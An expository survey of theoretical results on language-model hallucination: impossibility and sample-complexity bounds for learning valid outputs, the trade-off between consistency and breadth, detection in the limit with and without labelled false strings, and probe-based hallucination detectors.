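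A proper learner can't always pick the safest model in its family from training examples alone. The smallest counterexample in the paper has a family of two models. One produces only strings from a set A₁, the other only strings from a set A₂, and all the training examples come from a third set A, which overlaps with neither. The set of valid outputs is either A ∪ A₁ or A ∪ A₂. The examples look the same in both cases, so whichever model the learner picks, in one of the cases all of that model's outputs are invalid and all of the other model's are valid.

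Wu and colleagues concede that this example is artificial because the training data have nothing in common with either model. Their main impossibility theorem removes that feature. The outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with one model uniform over the lower half of that range and the other uniform over the upper half. In one scenario, every number in the lower half is valid, but only finitely many randomly scattered points in the upper half are. The demonstrator draws half of its examples from the lower half and the rest from those scattered points. The other scenario swaps the roles of the two halves.

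In both scenarios the examples spread evenly over the whole range. Only a repetition could reveal the scatter, since a finite set of points can produce the same number twice. With 1,000 examples and a scatter of two million points, the chance of a repetition is about 6 per cent, and an adversary can choose a larger scatter for a larger sample. The learner therefore has little better than an even chance of avoiding the model whose outputs are all invalid.

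This theorem covers only proper learners, so it is narrower than the summary by Wu and colleagues, who describe it as the impossibility of learning without hallucination from the training data alone. An improper learner can avoid hallucination by repeating its training examples. A single validity query would also be enough to distinguish the two scenarios, because a number drawn at random from the lower half is valid in one and almost certainly invalid in the other.

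### Facts from a class of limited complexity

Wu and colleagues assume that the set of valid outputs belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, so that a learner can go safely beyond its examples. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of sets is. It is the size of the largest group of points from which sets in the class can pick out every possible selection. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. The missing-number list has VC dimension 1, because a candidate can leave out 7 or 8 but not both.

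If the VC dimension is d and δ is the permitted chance of failure, an improper learner can keep its hallucination rate below ε with

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

valid examples and no queries. The learner keeps every candidate set that contains all the examples. It then considers only those distributions that put less than ε of their probability outside each remaining candidate. The true set is always one of the candidates, so all these distributions are safe. Among them the learner picks the one that scores highest on some measure of information, such as entropy or the share of outputs that are not in the training sample. With enough examples, the demonstrator itself very probably passes the safety test, so the chosen model is at least as informative as the demonstrator.

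On the missing-number list, a distribution passes if it gives every number not yet seen a probability below ε. Suppose ε is 0.01. The demonstrator can give a probability of 1 per cent or more to at most 100 numbers. With 95 per cent confidence, about 760 examples are enough to include all of these, after which the demonstrator's distribution passes.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the information measure compares only how much of the output is new, not what it contains. Suppose the demonstrator produces only numbers above a million. A model that outputs the numbers from 1 to 1,000 equally often passes the safety test and produces nothing from the training sample, so it gets the highest possible score for new outputs. But it covers none of the true distribution, so it would fail the 2018 coverage test. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their learning rule is not computationally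 efficient.

The number of examples cannot be much lower in general. For some classes of VC dimension d, Wu and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples if it must produce new outputs at least as often as the demonstrator does. In their construction, the demonstrator nearly always repeats one known output and rarely produces one of d others, which are hidden among 2d possibilities. Until the learner has seen many of the d, at least half of the possibilities it has not seen are invalid.

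A proper learner can fail even if it knows that only two sets of facts are possible. Suppose each set has 100 members, they share exactly one, and the demonstrator always produces the shared member. If the family contains only the uniform distributions over the two sets, a learner that picks the wrong one hallucinates 99 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues avoid this by also assuming that the demonstrator is informative enough to rule out the candidates on which the family has no safe model. If the demonstrator produced other members of the true set 1 per cent of the time, 300 examples would identify the true set with about 95 per cent confidence.

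### When the family contains the true distribution

Rittler and Chaudhuri pursue the same goal as the 2018 paper and assume that the model family Q contains the true distribution. In this setting, the learner minimises the log-loss, which amounts to maximum likelihood, and needs no queries.

A model whose outputs are invalid more than 1 per cent of the time gives all samples of 1,000 valid outputs a combined probability of less than 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The samples that are at least as probable under this model as under the true distribution therefore have a total true probability below the same limit. Multiplying that limit by the number of models in the family bounds the chance that any such model fits the observed sample better than the true distribution does.

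With a similar argument for the distance, Rittler and Chaudhuri show that the best-fitting model has invalidity at most ε₂ and is within total variation distance ε₁ of the true distribution, with a chance of failure of about δ, if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{2\,(\log|Q|+\log(1/\delta))}{\min(\varepsilon_1^2,\ \varepsilon_2)}.$$

For a family of 2²⁰ models, with ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 and δ = 1/4, this is about 3,050 examples. A learner that relied only on closeness to the true distribution to ensure validity would have to get within a distance of 0.01, which would take about 305,000 examples by the same formula.

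The dependence on ε₂ is the best possible for a proper learner. Suppose the true distribution is uniform either from 0 to 0.98 or from 0.02 to 1, and everything outside its range is invalid. A learner that picks the wrong distribution produces invalid outputs about 2 per cent of the time. With twelve examples, there is about a 78 per cent chance that all of them fall where the two ranges overlap, in which case the learner has to guess.

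A small distance does not guarantee a low log-loss, because without a cap the loss can be infinite if the model misses a single output. Rittler and Chaudhuri fix this by mixing in a small amount of the uniform distribution over all outputs, with weight min(ε₁, ε₂)/8. Here, about one output in 800 comes from the uniform distribution, which keeps the invalidity within its limit even if all of those outputs are invalid. The proof needs upper and lower bounds on the models' densities, and the number of examples rises by a logarithmic factor.

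### Assuming a rule for correct answers

Assuming that the family contains the true distribution means assuming something about which answers are correct and about how often the people who wrote the examples gave each one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a known finite class R. Their learner sees one correct answer to each example question and has to give some correct answer to each new question. They show that their assumption is strictly weaker than the first when the demonstrated answers are always correct.

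Under the weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail however large the sample is. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 101 and a rival rule accepts 100. The rules have only one accepted answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives it. If each model chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts, the rival's model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100, and the true rule's model gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore always selects the rival's model, which is wrong 99 per cent of the time.

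Joshi and colleagues give each rule in R a starting weight of 1, and their learner chooses the answer for which the rules that accept it have the most total weight. It then receives a demonstrated answer, drops every rule that rejects it, and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer. The learner is never told whether its answer was correct, but it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 20 for a class of 2²⁰ rules.

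The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the dropped rules weigh at least as much as the doubling adds, and the total weight never rises. The learner never drops the true rule, whose weight doubles with every mistake. After 21 mistakes, the true rule would weigh more than all the rules did at the start, so the learner must make fewer than 21. In the example with 200 answers, both rules accept the shared answer, so the learner gives it from the start.

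These bounds are weaker for large classes. If R contains every setting of a neural network with a billion 32-bit weights, the learner may make up to 32 billion mistakes. For a family Q of that size, Rittler and Chaudhuri's bound is more than four trillion examples with the tolerances used above. Enlarging the family makes it more likely to contain the true distribution but weakens the guarantee.

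### When the valid region has a simple shape

Rittler and Chaudhuri also consider a learner that can make queries and knows that the valid region belongs to a class of VC dimension D. The true distribution no longer has to belong to the family. The learner first fits a model without regard to validity, then samples from it and queries the samples. Next it finds a region in the class that agrees with all the answers and contains the training examples. The final model is the fitted model restricted to this region.

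In the L-shaped example of the previous section, the best-fitting rectangle is the whole square, with 36 per cent of its outputs invalid. Suppose the learner knows that the invalid part is a rectangle in the upper right corner. The class of such rectangles has VC dimension 2, so the learner needs only a few queries to find roughly where the corner begins. Removing that corner from the square leaves a model that covers nearly all of the L and little else, whereas the best fully valid rectangle covers only 62.5 per cent of the true examples.

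Restricting a model magnifies errors in the estimated region. If only 1 per cent of the fitted model's outputs are valid, the restriction makes the outputs that remain about a hundred times more probable, including any invalid ones that slip through. The number of queries therefore depends on a lower bound γ on the validity of the models:

$$O\!\left(\frac{D\log(1/(\gamma\varepsilon_2))+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon_2}\right).$$

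If every model with low loss has validity above some constant, the bound no longer depends on γ. If this isn't guaranteed but the learner knows one distribution with constant validity, it can mix in a little of that distribution, and ε₁ replaces γ in the bound. This second version uses the capped log-loss and assumes that the models' densities are bounded above.

The table compares these results with the worst case, using the same numbers as before, a loss of at most 1, and D = 14, which is close to log |Q|. It leaves out unknown constants, so small differences between rows mean little.

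| What the learner assumes | Examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the valid region or the true distribution | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Valid region in a VC class, one distribution of constant validity known | 1,900 | 98,000 |
| Valid region in a VC class, all low-loss models of constant validity | 1,900 | 6,600 |
| True distribution in the family | 3,050 | 0 |

Knowing the shape of the valid region helps a great deal if the fitted model is already fairly valid, but may not help at all otherwise. Rittler and Chaudhuri note that the learner could sometimes need even fewer queries if it chose them actively instead of sampling them. For example, if the valid region is everything below an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, seven queries are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01, because each answer halves the remaining range.

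### Assumptions for a learner that must never err

These results all allow a small share of invalid outputs. In their 2026 paper, Hanneke and colleagues ask what a learner must assume if no invalid outputs are allowed, a problem Leslie Valiant posed in 1984. Assuming a finite VC dimension is not enough, because the missing-number list has VC dimension 1, and such a learner fails on it even with queries.

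Without queries, whether a learner can succeed depends on the VC dimension of the class after adding every intersection of finitely many of its sets. Adding intersections changes little for intervals, because two overlapping intervals intersect in another interval, and a learner can safely include everything between its smallest and largest examples. Intersections of the missing-number sets can leave out any finite group of numbers, so their VC dimension is infinite.

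For finite domains, the 2026 paper gives an exact condition for learning with queries. Whatever valid examples the learner has, there must be a short series of queries whose answers would prove all of them valid. For intervals, it is enough to query the smallest and largest examples. On a long but finite missing-number list, the learner would have to query every example.

Some assumptions help only in combination with queries. Suppose the valid region is one side of an unknown straight line, and the examples lie on a circle. For any other point on the circle, some line separates it from all the examples, so a learner without queries can never safely include it. With queries, the problem is solvable in any number of dimensions, and the number of queries grows only as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε.

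### When the assumption is wrong

An assumption about which facts are possible, such as that at most one number is invalid or that the boundary is straight, also has to come from outside the sample. Wu and colleagues liken their assumption to the human feedback that developers use after the initial training of a language model. But unlike a query, which returns a fact about a particular output, an assumption can be false, and the learner may never find out.

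Suppose a learner relies on the missing-number list and outputs the numbers from 1 to 1,000 equally often, but 250 of them are invalid. The list implies that at most 0.1 per cent of its outputs are invalid, when the true figure is 25 per cent. Valid examples cannot expose this error, because N is one of the candidates, and valid examples can only show that the assumed sets are too small.

An assumption about the true distribution is easier to test, since the learner can compare its model with fresh examples. If the learner fits a bell curve to data that stop abruptly at 1.5, it can detect the sharp edge with enough examples. But this test also fails on the construction with the scattered points. A thousand examples from it usually look like a uniform sample between 0 and 1, so a family that contains the uniform distribution seems to fit perfectly. Yet half of the uniform model's outputs are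 invalid. If the learner queried ten of them, the chance that all ten were valid would be less than one in a thousand.

A learner that relies on an assumption therefore has good reason to keep some queries for checking the result. The number of queries needed for this check does not grow with the size of the family. About 4 per cent of the bell curve's outputs are invalid, so 300 queries would fail to find an invalid output only about once in 200,000 attempts. The check does not show which assumption would be right, and a new model fitted under the same false assumption needs a new check.

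## Labelled false statements and the range of what a model can say

The learner in the 2018 paper by Hanneke and colleagues may leave out valid outputs, as long as it covers about as much of the true distribution as the best fully valid model in its family. A stricter standard requires a model that can produce every valid string and no invalid one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists of candidates, ordinary language models cannot meet this standard from positive examples alone, but that a learner can meet it for every countable list if it also receives labelled negatives.

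### Consistency and breadth

In their setting, a trained model, or generator, is a probability distribution over strings. Its support is the set of strings that it produces with positive probability. The training sample Sₙ contains n random draws from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in K and to nothing else. From this sample the algorithm learns a generator Gₙ, which should produce strings of K that are not in the sample. The two requirements are

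$$\text{consistency: }\Pr[\mathrm{supp}(G_n)\subseteq K\setminus S_n]\to 1,\qquad \text{breadth: }\Pr[\mathrm{supp}(G_n)\supseteq K\setminus S_n]\to 1,$$

as n grows. If an algorithm meets both, the support of its generator is eventually very likely to be exactly the unseen part of K. It makes no difference to the results on breadth whether the generator may also repeat training examples, because a simple program can add them to the output or filter them out.

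An algorithm without breadth has mode collapse by definition. The term comes from research on GANs, where it describes a network that produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data.

Consistency and breadth are each easy to achieve without the other. A softmax model with no cut-off gives every string some probability, so it has breadth but is not consistent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is consistent but outputs one string at a time.

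The definitions ignore how probable each string is. A generator that produces a single false string once in a trillion outputs is not consistent. A generator has breadth even if it repeats one sentence 99.99 per cent of the time, as long as it spreads the remaining probability over the rest of K. Breadth differs in this way from coverage in the 2018 paper, which depends on probability.

On the missing-number list, a learner whose sample lacks 7 risks failure whether or not its generator can produce 7. The generator hallucinates if it can produce 7 and K is N∖{7}, and it lacks breadth if it cannot produce 7 and K is N.

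### The impossibility theorem

The paper's main negative result, Theorem 3.3, covers algorithms whose generators have decidable support. This means that for each generator, a program exists that can determine, for any string, whether the generator can produce it. Neither the developer nor the user needs to have this program.

Language models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time meet this condition. To decide whether such a model can produce a sentence, the program feeds the sentence to the model token by token and reads the probability of each next token. The model can produce the sentence if and only if every one of these probabilities is above zero. If the sampling procedure keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, the program checks that each token of the sentence is among those 50.

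Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to any generator that works token by token and always finishes computing the next token, even if it calls a code interpreter or another model along the way. Such a generator uses only finitely many random bits for each token, so the program can try every combination. The result fails for some generators outside this class, because a generator's support can depend on whether some other program ever halts, which no general procedure can decide.

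The theorem applies to every countable list that fails Angluin's condition, such as the missing-number list or the list of all regular languages. For any algorithm in the class, there is a language K on the list, and a distribution over K, for which the probability of failing to match K∖Sₙ does not go to zero as the sample grows. Without the breadth requirement, an algorithm's probability of error can fall exponentially on the same list. If the list meets Angluin's condition, an algorithm in the class can achieve consistency and breadth together at a nearly exponential rate.

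### Turning a generator into an identifier

The proof assumes that an algorithm achieves both properties on a list that fails Angluin's condition, and uses that algorithm to identify K. If the generator's support is exactly right, any string that is in neither the support nor the sample must be invalid, so the program that decides the support can supply all the negative labels that the sample lacks. Sampling from the generator would not be enough, because its outputs would only be more positive examples.

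The identifier numbers all possible strings x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and then works as follows.

1. Train the generator on n examples.
2. Mark each of the strings x₁ to xₙ as valid if it is in the sample or in the generator's support, and as invalid otherwise.
3. Among the first n candidates, guess the first one that agrees with all n marks.

Whenever the generator's support is exactly right, all the marks are correct. Step 3 then applies the rule that identifies K from Gold's informant, so the guess is K once n is large enough. From then on, the identifier fails only if the generator does, so the identifier's probability of error also goes to zero.

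This contradicts the failure of Angluin's condition only if identification is no easier from random examples than from an adversary's text. In some other learning problems, random examples do make the task easier. Angluin showed in 1988 that if a list fails her condition, then for any learner there is some distribution on which it fails to settle on a correct guess with probability at least 1/3. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that the learner names a wrong language infinitely often with at least the same probability.

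A gap remains, because a learner could make infinitely many errors even if its probability of error went to zero. The proof closes this gap with a majority vote. If the probability of error went to zero, a learner could split its sample into batches, make one guess from each, and choose the most common guess. The vote would fail so rarely that the sum of its failure probabilities over all sample sizes would be finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the vote would then fail only finitely often with probability 1, but the strengthened version of Angluin's result rules that out.

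### How much range a model has to lose

Theorem 3.3 does not show how much of K a consistent generator has to leave out. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, study a weaker requirement that they call exhaustive generation. They imagine that the examples stop at some step and the algorithm goes on generating by itself forever. From some step onward, two things must be true whenever the examples stop:

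- Only finitely many of the strings it would go on to generate are invalid.
- These strings, together with the examples and the strings it has already generated, include all of K.

This is easy on the missing-number list. The algorithm can ignore its examples and output 1, 2, 3 and so on. If 7 is invalid, it makes only one error, when it reaches 7, and it eventually produces every valid number. Yet Charikar and Pabbaraju also prove that no generator can achieve exact breadth on this list (they use all the integers instead of the natural numbers). Their adversary works much like the one that defeats identification on the same list.

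For other lists of candidates, even the weaker requirement is impossible to meet. Suppose the candidates are ℤ, the set of all integers, and, for each integer c, the set of integers from c upward. An adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm, if left to itself, would generate only finitely many numbers below 0. This must happen eventually, because K may be the set of integers from 0 upward. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward from there until the algorithm would generate only finitely many numbers below −1. The adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on.

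The adversary eventually shows every integer, so K is ℤ. But at infinitely many steps, the examples, past outputs and future outputs together contain only finitely many of the numbers below some cutoff, so they leave out infinitely many valid numbers. The argument does not assume that the support is decidable, and a version of it also rules out randomised algorithms that meet each requirement with probability above 1/2. Kalavasis and colleagues had left open whether some more unusual kind of generator could achieve consistency and breadth on every countable list, and this argument settled the question.

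Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then removed the restriction on generators. They prove that exact breadth is possible if and only if the list is identifiable from positive examples. They also study approximate breadth, which requires every output to be valid but lets the generator leave out finitely many strings of K. This is possible if and only if the list meets a weaker version of Angluin's condition, in which a language's tell-tale may also fit smaller candidates, provided each candidate lacks only finitely many of that language's strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found that essentially the same condition determines whether exhaustive generation is possible.

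The missing-number list meets the weaker condition, approximate breadth. After seeing n examples, a generator can produce all the numbers above n and no others. Once n is at least as large as the missing number, every output is valid and only finitely many valid numbers are left out. Approximate breadth is therefore a low standard, since this generator uses only the number of examples it has seen. Even so, the regular languages do not meet it.

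The support of this generator also changes with every new example. A generator is stable if its support eventually stops changing, as might happen when developers lower the learning rate and end training. The later paper proves that a stable generator can achieve approximate breadth only on identifiable lists, so requiring stability removes the advantage of accepting approximate breadth.

Other standards are just as hard to meet. Kalavasis and colleagues consider any property that a generator can have with respect to at most one language, such as hallucinating at a lower rate if K is the target than if any other candidate is. No algorithm can guarantee such a property in the limit unless the list meets Angluin's original condition, because a generator that has the property for K identifies K among the candidates.

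These results still allow a compromise between consistency and breadth. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later designed an algorithm that eventually produces only valid outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues report that it still covers a substantial fraction of K. They also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained GPT models on artificial grammars, as a sign that real models can combine imperfect consistency with imperfect breadth. They leave open how much of K a generator must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate.

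### Labels for every string

A learner can do more if each example is a string correctly labelled as valid or invalid, and every possible string has a positive probability of being drawn. Theorem 3.13 of the 2024 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues shows that the learner can then identify K for every countable list, with a probability of error that falls exponentially.

A learner that has identified K can easily generate with breadth. It samples a string from a distribution that gives every possible string nonzero probability, outputs the string if it belongs to K, and otherwise samples again. For example, if K is N∖{7}, the learner samples natural numbers and discards 7.

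The learner can identify K with Gold's rule, the third step of the identifier above, using real labels in place of the marks taken from the generator. If K first appears at position z on the list, z − 1 wrong candidates come before it. For each of them, choose a string on which it differs from K, and let p be the probability of the least likely of these strings. The chance that a given one of them has not appeared after n draws is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding up these chances gives

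$$\Pr[\text{wrong guess after } n \text{ draws}]\le (z-1)\,e^{-pn}.$$

An error has an exponential rate if it is at most C·e^(−cn) for every n, where C and c are positive constants that may depend on the distribution but not on n. Here C is z − 1 and c is p.

Suppose the missing-number list is N, N∖{1}, N∖{2} and so on, and K is N∖{7}. The learner guesses N until it receives the label "7 is invalid", and guesses N∖{7} from then on. If K is N instead, the learner's first guess is correct, but it can never confirm this from the labels.

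The time this takes depends on how often 7 comes up. The table gives the probability that the guess is still wrong.

| Labelled draws | 7 has probability 1 in 1,000 | 7 has probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

Both columns show an exponential rate, but the second needs a thousand times as many labels. The learner has no access to p, so it cannot determine which column applies.

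No learner's error can fall faster than exponentially if two different candidates share a string. If each draw has a 1 in 2 chance of being that string, the learner has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of seeing nothing else in n draws. It then cannot tell the two candidates apart, and for at least one of them its guess is wrong at least half of the time.

Kalavasis and colleagues give a more general proof of the theorem that works for any learner that identifies K in the limit from labelled examples. Their algorithm divides half of the sample into batches and runs the learner on each batch. It uses the labels in the other half to check how many of the resulting guesses are wrong. It then chooses the smallest batch size at which fewer than a quarter of the guesses contradict a label, and takes a majority vote.

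Negative labels also let the learner measure its own errors. This test would not work with positive examples alone, because a guess that is too large agrees with all of them. The algorithm would have to increase the batch size slowly without knowing when it was large enough, which is why the rate for positive examples is only nearly exponential.

### When only some false statements have labels

Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that the human feedback developers use after initial training can be crucial for reducing hallucination while limiting mode collapse. The impossibility theorem supports part of this, since positive examples alone are not enough. Labels can supply what is missing, but an assumption that shortens the list can also be enough, as when N is removed from the missing-number list.

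The positive theorem is weaker evidence for their conclusion, because it assumes that every false string will eventually receive a label. Fact-checkers can label only finitely many statements, and most false statements will never come up.

Gold's rule needs only enough labels to eliminate the wrong candidates ahead of K, not a label for every string. How many that takes depends on the list. If the candidates are ℤ and the sets of integers from some c upward, a single negative label for any false number is enough. The learner guesses ℤ until it sees a negative label. After that, K must have a smallest member, and the learner guesses that this is the smallest valid number seen so far. Without labels, even exhaustive generation was impossible for this list.

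On the missing-number list, one label is also enough if it marks the one false number. If the list is expanded to allow any finite set of numbers to be missing, every false number needs a label. Suppose 1,000 numbers are false and fact-checkers label 999 of them. A learner that treats all unlabelled numbers as valid can still produce the last false one. A learner that withholds every small number it has not seen can avoid this error, but it may also withhold many valid numbers. The trade-off between consistency and breadth therefore remains when any false numbers are unlabelled.

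For the regular languages, no finite set of labelled falsehoods is enough. The set of all strings except the labelled ones is a regular language. Any finite set of examples from it also fits smaller regular languages that exclude the labelled strings and infinitely many others. The remaining candidates therefore still fail the weaker version of Angluin's condition, so no learner can achieve even approximate breadth on all of them.

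| Candidates for K | Exact breadth from positive examples | Approximate breadth from positive examples | False strings that need labels for exact breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, or N without one number | no | yes | the one false number |
| ℤ, or all integers from some c upward | no | no | any one false number |
| N without any finite set of numbers | no | yes | every false number |
| Infinite regular languages | no | no | no finite set is enough |

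Whether a modest amount of feedback can limit both hallucination and mode collapse therefore depends on how far each label generalises. If a language model learns from one correction that a whole family of similar statements is false, it is like the learner on the second list. If it learns only to avoid the corrected statement, it is closer to the learner on the third. The theorem does not show which case is more realistic, because it holds for any countable list and assumes enough labels for the worst one.

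The theorem also assumes that the labels are always correct. Gold's rule eliminates a candidate after a single disagreement, so if K is N∖{7} and a fact-checker wrongly labels 12 as invalid, the learner rejects K and never returns to it. Some feedback contains no such labels. When raters only choose the better of two answers, both may be true or both false, so their choice does not show whether either belongs to K.

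## Training a detector of hallucinations

Labels that mark strings as false let a learner generate with full breadth, and they can also help check an existing model. Karbasi and colleagues study detectors, programs that examine a finished language model and decide whether it hallucinates. They ask whether detection is as easy as generation, which is possible for every countable list of candidates, or as hard as identification, which is possible only for lists that meet Angluin's condition.

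### The detection game

An adversary picks a language K from the list, an order in which to present K's strings, and a set G of all the strings that the model under test can produce. G can be any set of strings, on the list or not. The model hallucinates if G contains any string outside K.

At each step, the detector receives the next example from K. It can then query whether each of finitely many strings belongs to G, and the answers are always correct. It cannot query membership in K. It then outputs 1 to indicate that G is contained in K, or 0 to indicate that the model hallucinates. Detection in the limit means that for every choice of K, G and order of examples, the outputs are correct from some finite step onward. As in Gold's setting, the detector receives no feedback on whether its earlier outputs were correct.

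The adversary that defeats identification on the missing-number list also defeats detection. Let G be N, so the model can produce every number. While the adversary withholds a number, the detector must eventually report a hallucination, because that number may be invalid. Once it does, the adversary shows the number and withholds another. If this goes on forever, K is N and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

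### The equivalence with identification

Theorem 2.1 of the paper generalises this example. A countable list allows detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification in the limit.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector gives the examples to the identifier and gets back its current guess at K. It then checks the first t possible strings and reports a hallucination if any of them belongs to G but not to the guess. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector raises no more false alarms, because a model without false outputs has no string outside K. If the model does have a string outside K, the detector finds it when t reaches that string's position in the numbering of all strings.

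Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with a list whose i-th candidate is the set of multiples of i. Suppose K is the set of even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does. An identifier for this list can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. If the examples begin 12, 24, 36, 48, 8, 18, the detector built from this identifier gives these results.

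| Step | New example | Guess at K | Verdict on multiples of 4 | Verdict on multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | multiples of 12 | valid | valid (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | multiples of 12 | valid | valid (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | multiples of 12 | valid | hallucinates |
| 4 | 48 | multiples of 12 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates |
| 5 | 8 | multiples of 4 | valid | hallucinates |
| 6 | 18 | multiples of 2 | valid | hallucinates |

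The detector raises a false alarm at step 4 because it checks the number 4 against a guess that is still too small. From step 6 on, the guess and both verdicts are correct.

Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly write that their theorem rules out a detector for this list. The list meets Angluin's condition, as defined in their appendix, because the single number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i. Any candidate that contains i also contains all of its multiples. The error affects only the example, and either the missing-number list or the regular languages would have worked in its place.

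The other half of the proof turns a detector into an identifier by testing each candidate as though it were the output set of a language model. At step t, the identifier does the following.

1. Take the first t candidates and discard those that lack any of the examples so far.
2. Run a separate copy of the detector on each remaining candidate.
3. Guess the first one that the detector judges free of hallucinations.

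Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list. If one of them lacks a string of K, that string eventually appears among the examples and rules the candidate out. Otherwise the candidate is a proper superset of K, so it contains false strings, and the detector eventually rejects it. The detector eventually accepts K, which contains no false strings. So after some finite step, K is the first candidate to pass both tests, and the guess remains K.

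The proof applies the detector only to sets on the list, so detection remains impossible for an unidentifiable list even if G is guaranteed to be on it. Generation is easier than detection. On the missing-number list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually produces only valid numbers, but no detector can correctly decide for every model whether its outputs are all valid.

### Detection with labelled examples

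In the second version of the game, the adversary presents an informant instead of a text, so every possible string eventually appears with a correct label. Detection in the limit is then possible for every countable list (Theorem 2.3).

Each time the detector receives a string labeled "invalid", it checks whether G contains that string. It reports a hallucination if G contains any of the invalid strings received so far, and otherwise reports none.

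If the model never hallucinates, G contains no invalid string, so the verdict is correct at every step. If the model hallucinates, G contains an invalid string, which the adversary must present at some finite step, and the verdict is correct from then on.

This works for every countable list of candidates for K because the algorithm never uses the list, whereas Gold's rule for identification does. The algorithm also doesn't use the strings labelled "valid", and it changes its verdict at most once.

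Suppose K is N∖{7}. A model that produces only even numbers correctly passes at every step. A model that produces every number passes until the label "7 is invalid" arrives. That label proves that the model hallucinates, but no label ever proves that a model is free of hallucinations.

One label marking a string as false can be enough to detect that a model hallucinates, provided the model can produce that string. For the list of candidate languages in which any finite set of numbers may be missing, a generator with full breadth needs a label for every false number, but a detector needs only one to show that a model producing every number hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs in general.

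The algorithm's simplicity also limits what Theorem 2.3 shows about trained detectors. The algorithm checks the model's output for known falsehoods and learns nothing about unlabelled statements. A practical detector has to generalise from its labels to new statements, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it can.

### How the simplifications affect the two theorems

Both results assume that the detector has unlimited time and computing power, that the corpus is error-free, and that every statement is clearly true or false. These assumptions strengthen the impossibility result but weaken the positive theorem. For example, if a false statement is labelled only after a billion others, the detector may wrongly approve a model that can produce it at each of those billion earlier steps.

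The game also assumes that every valid string eventually appears. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) considers texts that never include some valid strings. One of its examples uses the missing-number list without N, which is identifiable from a complete text. Suppose the text contains only even numbers and the model can produce every number except 1. The model doesn't hallucinate if the invalid number is 1, but it does if the invalid number is 3, and the text is the same in both cases. An incomplete text can therefore make detection impossible even on a list that meets Angluin's condition.

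The game has no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues regard this as another simplification that makes the impossibility result stronger, and they expect both results to extend to a model with prompts. The labelled algorithm extends easily if each string consists of a prompt and an answer, but it then needs labels for false answers to the particular prompts that people use.

Judging the whole output set limits what the impossibility result shows, because a single false string makes a model count as hallucinating, however rarely the model produces it. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to detect whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, but they do not study this.

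Users often want to know whether a single answer is valid. In the limit, a detector can decide this for any list by treating the answer as false until it appears among the examples. The detector rejects invalid answers correctly from the start and accepts a valid answer once it appears, as it eventually will. This rule is useless in practice because it rejects every true statement that the corpus has not yet reached. The obstacle is that there is no limit on how long a valid answer can take to appear, which Theorem 2.1 does not address.

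The game also represents the model only by the set of strings it can produce. Many real detectors use the probabilities the model gives to its words, or the numbers it computes internally. An adversary could make these uninformative, but in a model trained on real text they may be correlated with truth. Karbasi and colleagues call negative examples fundamentally necessary for detection, but they prove only that correct examples alone are not enough for most lists. This leaves open whether other kinds of information could replace negative examples.

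### Detectors trained with and without labels

Experiments can test whether labels help a detector judge new statements, and many of them use probes. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the text is false.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. They collected answers from five open models to prompts on many subjects, including law and biography. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, then labelled each detail as supported or not. These answers and a set of answers to short trivia questions gave about 25,000 training samples.

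They compared the probes with scores that need no labels. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. The comparison uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false item higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Training the adapted probe also involves training small additions to the language model.

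| Test data | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

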